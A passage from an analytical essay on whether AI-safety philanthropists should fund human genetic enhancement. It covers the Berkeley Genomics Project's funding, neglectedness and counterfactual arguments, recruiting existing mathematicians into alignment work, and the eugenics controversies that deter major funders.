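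The project has so far produced conferences, recorded talks and articles, including a book-length review of technical methods and a report on identifying chromosomes. That report is the first of several on chromosome selection, which would assemble a child's genome from the best chromosomes of several cells. The project has also considered running a laboratory study of chromosome selection and setting up an independent body to check companies' polygenic scores.

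All this costs very little. Benson-Tilsen's profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, listed 24 donations to the project over about ten months, ending around January 2026. They totaled $106,502, including $75,000 from one donor, and Benson-Tilsen had withdrawn about $27,000. The project also accepts donations through another charity, so its income may have been higher. Donors gave direct AI safety work about 5,000 times as much in 2025.

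Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000, guessed that existential risk would fall by half if the technology worked and its beneficiaries grew up in time. Kennedy still worried that someone slightly cleverer than von Neumann might choose to make AI more powerful. Another donor mentioned knowing Benson-Tilsen personally, and a third called a small gift symbolic. Their support is encouraging for the project, but it doesn't provide the kind of evidence that a professional grantmaker's investigation would.

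Further donations to the Berkeley Genomics Project will probably do less than the first ones did. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, Benson-Tilsen says that donors have already covered the minimum the project needs to keep going. More money would pay for help with the next summit, academic consultants, a video editor, more events and perhaps some pay for Reid. He suggests that anyone thinking of giving more than $20,000 might also consider supporting scientific research directly. That is probably the better option for a donor who wants to speed up the biology.

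Yudkowsky and Soares offer to introduce biotechnology researchers, investors and policymakers to one another through a form on the If Anyone Builds It website. They say they aren't experts in the biology, and the page doesn't offer grants. Its reading list gives a good idea of how small the discussion is. Benson-Tilsen wrote four of the ten works, and Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, the founders of the defunct Bootstrap Bio, wrote another two.

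### The third person, or the hundred-thousandth?

Benson-Tilsen compares the 3,000th person in AI safety and the 300th in AI regulation with the third in enhancement, but the comparison depends on whom one counts. His AI figures are only roughly right, since the 2025 headcount found about 1,100 people in the two fields together. His enhancement figure is accurate if he means the staff of the Berkeley Genomics Project. It is too low if he means everyone deliberately trying to bring strong enhancement closer, since some of the roughly 100 people at the project's 2025 summit surely qualify. If there are 50 such people, a newcomer adds 2 per cent to the workforce, whereas a third person joining two others adds 50 per cent.

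The choice of what to count matters even more for money.

| What counts as work on enhancement | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The Berkeley Genomics Project | 2 people, $0.1 million in about ten months |
| Tallinn's 2026 enhancement round | $2–4 million |
| Known private investment in embryo editing | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Recent funding rounds for Neuralink and Merge Labs | $900 million |
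| Gene-editing companies of all kinds | A little over $4 billion raised in 2025 |

Even the last row leaves out most of fertility medicine, stem-cell biology and statistical genetics, large fields with their own public funding and paying patients. If every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, $1 million does about 900 times as much good in a field with $4 million as in one with $4 billion. A donor could therefore reach almost any conclusion about neglectedness by choosing how to define the field.

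A more useful measure of neglect is how much money goes to the step that will finish last. Suppose, using invented figures, that strong enhancement needs both healthy eggs grown from stem cells and a way of giving them hundreds of chosen genetic variants. Fertility companies spend $200 million a year on the eggs and will finish in 2040, while donors spend $2 million a year on the variants and will finish in 2050. Another $2 million a year for the variants might make strong enhancement possible several years sooner. But if the eggs also won't be ready until 2050, the extra money will save no time, however neglected the work on variants is.

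Benson-Tilsen gives a similar answer, saying "No and yes" when asked whether germline enhancement is neglected. He doesn't plan to improve on the large research fields or the companies already working on embryo selection, embryo editing and eggs from stem cells. He thinks the neglected part is the technology in between, which is too speculative for most companies and too applied, or too controversial, for most university scientists. This is a much better argument than the one about being the third person, but it depends on the in-between technology being the main bottleneck. He has called the epigenome the main obstacle, and fertility researchers have their own reasons to study that.

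### What would happen without donors?

Companies and governments will do a lot of the necessary work for their own reasons. Better polygenic scores are the clearest example, since embryo-screening companies compete to sell them and governments have funded many of the large databases used to develop them. Companies are unlikely to fund an independent body to check the scores, because each has little reason to pay for a test that may favour its rivals. Such a body would protect parents from misleading claims, but it would do little to reduce the risk from AI.

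Growing eggs from stem cells also has a market, since many people can't have genetically related children without it, so companies will keep working on it regardless of concerns about AGI. A grant is more likely to matter for human embryo research in the United States, because the federal government doesn't fund it. Private companies fill some of that gap, but they choose experiments that suit their products.

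Putting many chosen variants into one embryo looks more promising for a donor, because companies trying to correct a single disease gene don't need to learn how to do it. Yet Benson-Tilsen also argues that reducing common diseases takes almost the same technology as raising intelligence. I think he is right that this is a reason to expect progress, but it also makes philanthropy less important. If investors will eventually pay for embryos with a low risk of heart disease, they will develop most of what enhancement needs. A donor would then be paying to start earlier on technology that was coming anyway.

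Companies are already paying to improve the electrodes in brain implants, but they have less reason to study whether a healthy person with a million more connections would think any better. Benson-Tilsen would like someone to investigate that and to develop tests that detect a real increase in intelligence. A test whose scores didn't rise with practice would help researchers evaluate every method of enhancing adults, and donors could stop funding the ones that don't work.

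In *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why important work goes unfunded. Governments restrict their funding and have recently cut it, investors worry about regulation or think the science isn't ready, and philanthropists worry about publicity. Universities and companies also neglect shared resources, such as datasets and cell lines, that benefit everyone in a field but bring their creators little profit or prestige.

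Tallinn's round is well designed to supply these. By default, the Fund requires recipients to publish their work under open licences, so instructions for a cell line or an analysis program could help laboratories that never received a grant. But a company that needs patents to attract investors may turn down the money. The rule therefore works best for university laboratories and non-profit groups, and it makes grants less likely to fund work that a company would have done in secret anyway.

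If a large country decided to pursue strong enhancement, it could outspend Tallinn's round many times over in the first month. A small laboratory grant would then hardly matter, but early work on safety standards and open methods might still influence how that country went about it.

### Does a grant attract other money or replace it?

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, which describes a platform for coordinating donors, explains that investors want to be first into a good company because they get more shares for each dollar. Donors would rather be last, because if someone else pays for a good project, they can spend their own money on things that only they care about.

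A gift to a non-profit enhancement laboratory can therefore replace one from Tallinn, just as a gift to a policy group can replace one from Coefficient Giving. If the money Tallinn saves stays in the enhancement round, it goes to the next-best enhancement project. If it moves to the main round, the donor has mostly funded the next project on that list, which may well be direct AI safety work. Before giving, donors can ask the Fund where the money would go.

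Grants can also attract money from other donors. Tallinn makes some of his gifts as matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. In 2025, recipients could choose to have him add between 25 cents and $4 to each dollar they raised. At a rate of one to one, a $100,000 donation can bring the recipient another $100,000 from Tallinn. He would probably have spent an unclaimed pledge on something else useful, so the match adds less than $100,000 to the donor's impact.

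Early money for a company may have a larger effect if it pays for a result investors are waiting for. A general grant to a company that investors are already willing to fund would only save them the expense. Ovelle Bio received $667,000 for general support, and the announcement alone doesn't show whether the money paid for such a result or replaced what investors would have provided.

Funding the Berkeley Genomics Project is a bet that it will attract money from others. If $100,000 spent on conferences has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a $5 million investment in neglected research that nobody would otherwise have made, it brings in $250,000 on average. It is hard to establish that nobody would otherwise have made the investment, because people who attend a conference on reproductive technology are often already looking for something to invest in. The project itself lists, among the ways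 it could fail, that there may not be much philanthropic money to attract and that its goal may not be commercially viable.

### Is neglect a good sign?

Few people fund enhancement, which might be a sign that it is a poor use of money. How much this should worry a donor depends on why others stay away. American law, weak patents and fear of bad publicity would keep money out of even an excellent cause. But some people doubt that enhanced people can arrive before AGI, and if they are right, the cause is a poor one.

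Neglect is weaker evidence against enhancement if legal and social obstacles would deter funders even from a good cause. To illustrate with invented probabilities, a donor starts by giving enhancement a 30 per cent chance of being a good use of money, and expects a bad cause to be neglected 95 per cent of the time. If obstacles meant that a good cause would also be neglected 90 per cent of the time, seeing the neglect would lower the donor's estimate only to 29 per cent. If a good cause would be neglected just half the time, the estimate would fall to 18 per cent. Legal obstacles do apply to embryo editing in the United States, but not to a theoretical study of brain implants or a better intelligence test. Neglect of those cheap, legal projects is therefore stronger evidence against them, unless hardly anyone has thought of them.

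The results of Tallinn's round will be better evidence than the headcount. His rounds have often exceeded their estimates, so a total well below $2 million would suggest that good enhancement projects are scarce and the field needs scientists more than donors. If the total is near or above $4 million and Recommenders still have strong applications unfunded, money is probably the constraint.

Another donor would do well to start with those leftovers. After its 2025 round, the Fund published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for. If it does the same for enhancement, a donor could choose a project that experts have examined and that Tallinn has decided not to fund any further, so the gift would be much less likely to replace his.

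## Is it cheaper to recruit exceptional people who already exist?

Donors who want more brilliant people working on alignment could recruit some who are already alive, which can be very quick. In July 2026 the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. By the end of the month he had agreed to join OpenAI to work on safety, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026). Six weeks later he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Coefficient Giving is funding. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (Be Giant, 2026). That is about six months after he won the medal, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

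Very few of the world's most capable people have ever worked on alignment, so recruitment could make the field much stronger without any advances in biology. A donor can also stop funding it after a year if it isn't working.

### How many people are there to recruit?

If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, which is four standard deviations above the mean. That is about 250,000 people in a world of eight billion. Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. Even if all of them had IQs above 160, they would make up only about one in 420 of the people at that level.

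| IQ above | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected number among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.3 | 3.4 million |
| 160 | 4 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | 0.01 |

The last rows are unreliable, because tests can't measure an IQ of 190 and the bell curve may not hold that far out. The figure of 250,000 is probably too high, since malnutrition and bad schools keep many children from scoring as high as they could have.

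A donor could recruit only a small fraction of the 250,000. Suppose two-thirds are of working age, a third of those have enough technical education, a tenth of those have good research judgement, and a fifth of those would change fields for the right offer. That leaves about 1,100 people. All four fractions are guesses, and a strict cut-off at 160 leaves out many people who would be excellent at the work. Still, 1,100 recruits would double the number of people who worked on AI safety of any kind in 2025.

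### Talent that goes unused

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, provides better evidence of how much talent the world wastes. Each country sends up to six contestants, who all attempt the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, recording who had earned a doctorate in mathematics and counting each person's mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Because the sample includes every contestant, it isn't skewed toward people who later succeeded.

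Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point scored was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the strongest predictors of these outcomes. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments, but that multiple is imprecise because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won one.

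Contestants from poor countries produced much less than equally high scorers from rich ones. They were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, and they had 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations. (Agarwal and Gaule read the last two figures straight off a regression on logarithms, which overstates them. The 34 per cent should be nearer 29.)

Some of these people may have trained harder for the contest, or entered it mainly to get into a good university. Others may be doing valuable work that isn't published in mathematics journals, although the medallists among them were no more likely to be found in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. Weak universities at home and a lack of money probably also explain part of the gap.

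Closing the gap completely, for middle-income countries as well, would have raised the contestants' total publications by only about 10 per cent and their total citations by about 17 per cent. The world probably loses far more talent among children who never hear of the olympiad. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but won 64 per cent of the gold medals, about ten times as many per head as the rest of the world. Finding those children would be hard and possibly expensive.

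Helping the ones who do reach the olympiad would be cheap. About 26 contestants a year came from low-income countries during the study. Assuming a full scholarship costs $200,000, funding all of them would cost about $5 million a year, slightly more than Tallinn expects to spend on enhancement in 2026. They could start research in well under ten years, but most probably wouldn't choose alignment. Olympiads also test the ability to solve problems that the judges already know how to solve, and AI has made that ability less scarce.

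### What recruitment programmes achieve

Alignment programmes already turn away most of the people who apply. The mentoring programme MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7 per cent), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Its theory track, where the people most like Benson-Tilsen's geniuses would probably apply, had 687 applicants and made 36 offers.

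MATS might have rejected some very good people. Its review of its selection process (MATS 2026) found that information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the differences in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Application information probably predicts performance better across all applicants than these results suggest, because mentors rate only people who have already done well enough to be admitted. Ratings hardly changed over four cohorts, and the review concluded that quality depends more on who applies than on how MATS chooses among them. A donor looking for exceptional people should therefore spend more on getting them to apply than on better tests.

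Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says that each additional fellow costs $40,800 and that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. In an earlier survey the figure was 78 per cent, but only 72 people responded, or 46 per cent of the alumni at the time. If everyone who didn't respond had left the field, the true share would have been 36 per cent. Each alumnus who stays in the field therefore costs between $51,000 and $113,000. If half of them would have entered the field anyway, each additional researcher costs between $102,000 and $227,000.

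MATS mostly speeds up people who are already interested in AI safety. Kidd says that turning an outsider into a researcher takes a long time and that many drop out. MATS has about 100 mentors for the 120 or so fellows in each cohort. It is moving to three cohorts a year, and its autumn 2026 fellows receive $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, according to MATS. The extra cohort will also need mentors, who will have less time for their own research.

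A company can use a fellowship as a long job interview. Anthropic says more than 35 per cent of past participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program went on to work full time on safety at the company. It gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing a month.

Other programmes look specifically for mathematicians. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a four-week course with a $5,000 stipend. In April 2026 the course had 40 applicants for a class of 16. One reader of the announcement had taken introductory courses in calculus and probability and studied some further mathematics independently. The organisers replied that this would probably have been enough to get into the April class, so the course was a long way from attracting the best mathematicians in the world.

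Interest has grown since then. In August, Iliad (2026) added three cohorts to its research fellowship, citing the number and quality of its applicants. In *Announcing*, the notice for its autumn programmes, Iliad promises to select people on their estimated mathematical strength and offers fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertises a six-week residency for people with doctorates or similar experience, paying $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. These sums let a young researcher try the field for a few months, but are unlikely to persuade a professor who has an offer from OpenAI.

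### Would much higher pay work?

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) suggested paying people at the level of Terence Tao about $5 million to spend a year on alignment. Leading alignment researchers would choose whom to invite to a two-week retreat. Guests would bring their families and spend the first week reading and the second talking with researchers. Anyone who became really interested could then take a longer sabbatical. Colbourn thought that even people who don't care about luxuries might want the money to fund scholarships or an institute of their own.

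Yudkowsky had already dismissed the idea of hiring "legible geniuses from other fields". He thinks they earned their reputations in fields where it is easy to tell good work from bad, and may do much worse where it isn't. He also thinks they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties in alignment are, and that the donors paying them couldn't tell either. Colbourn replied that somebody should at least try it.

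Colbourn approached people privately about the proposal and says the main funders knew of it, but none was keen enough to pay for even a trial retreat, probably because they worried about what might go wrong. Colbourn now considers a ban on AGI development more urgent.

Ten such people would cost $50 million, less than 3 per cent of what donors gave to direct AI safety work in 2026. But $5 million would also pay an experienced independent researcher for about 20 years, so to be worth the money, each recruit would have to achieve as much in one year as that researcher would in 20. Differences that large do occur in mathematics, but nobody knows whether they carry over to alignment, especially for someone who came mainly for the money.

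The few known cases suggest that interest matters more than pay. Colbourn notes that Huawei hired four Fields medallists, but they all kept working on subjects close to their earlier research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that only an irresistible technical problem would draw him into alignment. Commenters on his blog then asked what it would take, OpenAI made him a serious offer, and he accepted. Tsimerman had worried about AI for years, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on the ways it could kill nearly everyone. A donor could start by asking a hundred leading scientists what would make them switch to alignment, as Aaronson's readers asked him.

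Funders who offer prizes don't have to pay people who produce nothing. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work on AI, shortly before the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it collapsed. Colbourn suggested paying $5 million for a year's work on a well-defined part of the problem and another $5 million for solving it. This arrangement would work better for proving a theorem than for answering a question whose answer the judges couldn't check.

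Able people can also do smaller jobs that don't require understanding the whole problem. One participant in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* proposed an office of mathematics graduate students who would formalise alignment researchers' ideas and check their proofs. The proposal looked sensible at the time, but AI can now do much of this work.

### Competition from AI companies

AI's success in mathematics has made mathematicians easier to recruit, because many of them now doubt that their old work has a future. AI companies are recruiting them too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math.

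In July 2026 an academic mathematician posted *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, which describes people who have led major research groups for decades and who went to OpenAI without having thought about existential risk for five minutes. The author has persuaded about 20 colleagues and students that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5 per cent, mostly by talking to them. These conversations seem to work because the people already trust the author, so a donor can't easily scale them up by paying strangers to have them.

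The same mathematician thinks it would be much easier to talk colleagues out of joining AI companies than to get them to work on alignment. That is probably right, but a mathematician who stays at a university doesn't add anything to alignment research, and the company may hire someone else.

Recruits can also end up making AI more powerful. Only one of the 72 people in MATS's early survey said they were working on AI capabilities, but people who had moved to that work may have been less likely to answer. Colbourn's plan is riskier, since someone who changes fields for $5 million may change again for more. Colbourn admits that this could be enough reason to reject the idea, and suggests asking people for a research plan before hiring them. Enhanced people could also join AI companies, but a donor can look at what an adult recruit has done and said before paying, which is impossible with an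 embryo.

### When is it better to create talent?

Benson-Tilsen doubts that recruitment can work. In the discussion below the mathematician's post, he wrote that he doesn't think anyone can feasibly direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. He believes that three times as much alignment research as the field has produced in two decades still wouldn't come close to a solution. He invited mathematicians to work on enhancement instead.

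His explanation for the failure supports enhancement less than he might like. He says first that people don't seem inclined to live with an unresolved question for years while keeping in mind how big it is. He then mentions overconfidence, and only after that suggests that people may not be intelligent enough. A higher IQ may not make people more patient or humble, and some living mathematicians already have these qualities. As examples of the way of working he has in mind, he names the late Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, who is still alive.

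Recruitment is clearly the better choice for people with an IQ of about 150, since a donor can hire one for less than a small laboratory experiment costs. But recruitment can't supply anyone with an IQ of 205 at any salary. If alignment needs such people, the only options are to create them or not to build superintelligence.

Between those extremes, the choice depends mostly on how much time is left. In the earlier cost example, $10 million for germline research lowered existential risk by about 0.005 percentage points at a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year. The same sum could cover 12 new alignment researchers, at $150,000 each to find and train them and $230,000 a year each to pay them for three years. They would enlarge a field of about 1,550 people by 0.8 per cent. If every doubling of the field does the same amount of good, recruitment does better if a three-year doubling would lower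 existential risk by more than 0.46 percentage points. That threshold falls to 0.09 points at a hazard rate of 10 per cent and to about 0.001 points at 20 per cent.

At 5 per cent, it is hard to say which option is better, because 0.46 points is a lot to expect from three years of extra research, but possible. Recruiting is the better choice for anyone who expects AGI sooner, unless they are almost certain that nobody alive today can help.

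Recruitment could also test that belief. Paying 30 of the world's best scientists $1 million a year each for five years would cost $150 million, about 8 per cent of what donors gave to direct AI safety work in 2026. If they made no progress, or concluded that the problem was beyond them, the case for enhancement would be much stronger. The test could still mislead if they produced a convincing but wrong solution, the mistake Yudkowsky expects unenhanced people to make.

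## Why have most AI-safety funders stayed out?

Jaan Tallinn appears to be the only major AI safety donor who has set money aside for enhancement. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants to reduce existential risk, seems to have published a reason for staying out. Most explanations in circulation are guesses by other people, some of whom have quarrelled with the funder they describe.

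### What Good Ventures has said

Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, makes grants on Coefficient Giving's advice. In June 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and that by default it wouldn't enter new causes in the near term. It explained that it had been working in too many areas, because each one took up a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It admitted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

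This policy is the closest thing to an official reason. Enhancement would have been a new cause, so the policy excluded it without anyone having to evaluate it. The policy may explain less today, because Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since 2024.

The announcement didn't name the areas that Good Ventures was leaving. They included farmed invertebrates and wild animals, according to a grantee's post, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. In the discussion under Alexander Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), one commenter added "gene editing" to the list but didn't know whether that included editing humans. So the withdrawal isn't evidence that Good Ventures ever considered human enhancement and rejected it. It is still informative because Moskovitz joined the discussion and described what makes an area burdensome for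 him.

Moskovitz objected when people summed up his reasons as "PR risk". He said that energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were also limited, more so than money. He had stopped funding areas that he wasn't convinced by and that could cause him a lot of pain. He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, and wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to find somebody he loathed on a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

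These exclusions aren't permanent. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on whether AI systems can have morally important interests, which it had dropped 16 months earlier. It had also become open to more right-of-centre AI policy work and to some research on the long-term future, but he didn't mention enhancement.

### What other people think the reasons are

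Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that owns Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where people interested in AI risk hold many of their events. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around the end of 2023. After that, Habryka says, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation to get funding, because the foundation's staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. Habryka may be biased, since he believes the new policy cut off funding to his own organisation.

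A commenter on the podcast, who admitted to knowing little of the background, offered a different explanation. They suggested that Moskovitz thinks some people around Lightcone hold racist views, and that he doesn't want to support racism whether or not anybody finds out. This explanation fits Moskovitz's own remarks about responsibility better than Habryka's does.

Which reading is right matters to anyone asking for a grant, because a funder who fears only bad headlines might give through an intermediary, but one with a moral objection wouldn't. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that he didn't control the choices.

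Funders probably also have more ordinary reasons, such as timing. An advocate's *FAQ* concedes that germline enhancement is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but says this argument has led people to put far too little money into it. Experts also doubt the methods. The psychologist Sophie von Stumm told Mother Jones that using polygenic scores to get smart children is "pretty impossible" at present. Few AI safety grantmakers know enough stem-cell biology to tell whether she or Benson-Tilsen is right. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen offers to pay an expert of a sceptic's choosing to criticise his technical arguments. A funder could take up that offer for a few thousand dollars, so lack of expertise is a good reason to delay a large grant, but not to ignore the field altogether.

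### Is it eugenics?

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's genes by influencing who has children or which children are born. In the twentieth century, governments pursued it by force. American authorities sterilised people they considered mentally disabled, and Nazi Germany used ideas about heredity to justify murdering millions. Even Elon Musk, who enjoys controversy, has said he avoided working on genetic optimisation because of what he called "the Hitler problem", Mother Jones reports.

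Defenders of embryo selection reply that Nazi eugenics was evil because it was coercive. Hitler's government decided who should live, whereas nobody forces parents to test their embryos. A state can also fund testing without requiring it. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease.

Benson-Tilsen takes this position further than most. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have or not have children, and wants international rules against governments forcing people to have children or choosing their children's personalities. He generally avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests that somebody has decided which people are better.

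Critics answer that people can feel compelled without a law. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many parents to use embryo editing reluctantly, because others are using it. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and can choose a different skin colour for a child. The parent might find the idea abhorrent and still feel that a responsible parent would do it. Parents who acted on that feeling would bring about what a racist official would have wanted, without any official ordering it.

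Another worry is that only some people could afford enhancement. In their 2025 editorial, the three gene and cell therapy societies warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that they also called for a ten-year worldwide ban on editing embryos for reproduction, and describes a coming market-driven eugenics of genetic "haves and have-nots". Disabled people may also feel judged by any programme designed to prevent the birth of people like them. Anomaly and Johnson's *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* lists discrimination against disabled and unenhanced people among the moral concerns about a world where enhancement is common.

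One reader of *New cause area* predicted that if Bulgaria adopted enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary too much, and come from too many backgrounds, to form a separate class, and that the technology should be cheap and available to everyone. That answer is reasonable for gains of a few points but less reassuring for the gains that matter to AI risk, since a group with an average IQ of 150 would hardly overlap with the rest of the population.

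The distinction between coercion and choice is also a better defense against the charge of eugenics for parents than for an AI safety funder. Parents who choose an embryo want something for their own child, but a foundation that funds the technology because it thinks humanity needs more geniuses has a goal for the population, as the old eugenicists did, even if it never coerces anyone.

Benson-Tilsen sees this danger and asks for a "motivational firewall" between his reasons for working on the technology and the purposes it should serve. The announcement *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* (2026) states that the field exists for children and their families, not for reducing existential risk. It tells people worried about AI to stay out unless they will put children and families above that goal.

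This would be a real safeguard if people kept to it. But a foundation whose staff must justify each grant by the AI risk it averts would find it awkward to promise to put AI risk second if the two purposes conflicted.

Some defenders have made the distinction harder to believe. According to Mother Jones, Jonathan Anomaly, now at the screening company Herasight, worried in his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" that successful, well-educated women were having too few children and that this would harm the gene pool, which is a concern about the population rather than about parents' freedom to choose.

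### The controversies

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for an email he sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email and said he didn't support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. Critics thought the apology inadequate, partly because he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned his words.

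Bostrom was one of the best-known writers on AI risk, and he had also co-written *The Reversal Test* and the standard estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. After his email surfaced in January 2023, a funder who cited those papers could expect someone to bring it up, even though it didn't make their arithmetic wrong.

The next scandal came in June 2024, when the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism, the use of supposedly scientific evidence to claim that some races are inferior. The newspaper also reported that the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX wanted back almost $5 million that had allegedly gone toward buying the property.

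Much of the argument was about Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), by an attendee, called the Guardian's report shabby and described sessions on mathematics and AI safety. A member of the team at Lighthaven, the venue, said that almost every paragraph of the Guardian's report contained an inaccuracy, and that Lighthaven had only rented space to a customer who chose the speakers.

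In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), an anonymous attendee agreed that the Guardian's article was flawed but thought its main claim was true. The attendee would put eight of the special guests at Manifest and a related event in the category of eugenics or "human biodiversity", a name some people use for claims about innate racial differences. The attendee mostly enjoyed the events, but described people cautiously testing how receptive new acquaintances were to racist ideas.

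The most worrying part for a funder is how many things the story linked to an AI-safety non-profit: a fraud, a conference about betting, and the views of guests someone else had invited. One commenter on Berger's post pointed out that journalists still called Lighthaven an effective altruist venue even though Moskovitz's money no longer supported it.

A year later, the Berkeley Genomics Project held its first summit there. The speakers included the geneticist George Church and Henry Greely, a law professor who had called He Jiankui's experiment "criminally reckless", so not everyone there was an enthusiast. But several participants told Undark that a blogger known for promoting race science was in the audience, which Benson-Tilsen could neither confirm nor deny.

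Before the 2026 summit, a reader asked what the organisers would do about speakers and guests with such views. One organiser replied that race was off-topic, that anyone advocating racism might have to leave, and that a few people would be turned away in advance, but that checking the private opinions of one or two hundred guests was neither feasible nor desirable. The organiser had also invited several people to speak about concerns over racism, without much success.

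These rules are sensible, but a reporter could still find one embarrassing guest. Some people who know the embryo-selection business have also drawn complaints for attending Manifest. The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes about the influence of race science on effective altruism, lists speakers he finds objectionable at every Manifest from 2023 to 2026. Two of them are Anomaly and Stephen Hsu, who co-founded the first company to offer polygenic embryo screening. A conference on embryo selection has obvious reasons to invite both, but doing so would understandably make Thorstad's readers suspicious.

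The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much broader accusation, set out in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition survive among AI developers, and that talk of "safety" helps those developers avoid accountability.

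Gebru and Torres link AI safety to eugenics through history and shared attitudes. A belief with ugly origins can still be true, so their argument doesn't show that AI is safe or that alignment research is useless. But it does make an enhancement grant unusually awkward for an AI safety funder, because the link would be much easier to argue if a foundation paid for both alignment research and genetic selection for intelligence.

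### Objections within effective altruism

Some of the strongest opposition comes from people these funders might want to hire or support. One commenter on *New cause area* linked to half a dozen earlier arguments about genetics on the Effective Altruism Forum and said they were tired of writing the same reply every six months. In their view, each new discussion damages the movement's credibility in global health, undermines work in poor countries, and drives away members of groups that suffered under eugenics. They wanted the movement's leaders to condemn eugenics loudly.

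Benson-Tilsen replied that he hadn't known about most of those discussions, and asked to talk to anyone the subject had put off. He conceded that even if there were a good way to pursue the technology, a newcomer might need a lot of explanation to distinguish it from eugenics.

Others objected on practical grounds rather than on principle. A commenter on *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* thought the movement had a limited number of "controversy points" and should use them where they would do the most good. The commenter also doubted that donors would add much to what researchers and companies were already doing. These objections reinforce each other, because a funder that attracts controversy by supporting work that would have happened anyway achieves nothing.

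Benson-Tilsen thinks that if effective altruists have decided against enhancement, they owe everyone a public statement. That seems fair, but Moskovitz has said he prefers not to give detailed reasons because people use each new piece of information to attack him. Funders with this experience would keep quiet whether their objection was eugenics, timing or biology, so their silence doesn't show which it is.

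### How a small grant can cost a large funder

A controversial grant can reduce the value of a funder's other work. Legislative staff might stop taking calls from an AI policy group if its main donor were in the news for funding "designer babies". A good job candidate might go elsewhere, and an unrelated charity might have to spend weeks answering questions about its backer.

Something like this happened to Moskovitz. In 2019 his foundation gave money to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz says he didn't vote for Boudin. Many people in the city still blamed him, and a public explanation helped only a little.

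The possible damage can be included in a cost-effectiveness estimate. Suppose a funder makes a grant of G dollars and spends B dollars on everything else. If the grant has a probability p of causing a scandal that destroys a share L of the value of the other work, the expected loss is p × L × B. To break even, each dollar of the grant must do

(G + p × L × B) ÷ G

times as much good as a dollar of the funder's usual grants.

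The table applies this to a $2 million enhancement grant, with invented probabilities.

| Other spending at risk | 2% chance of losing 1% of its value | 10% chance of losing 3% of its value |
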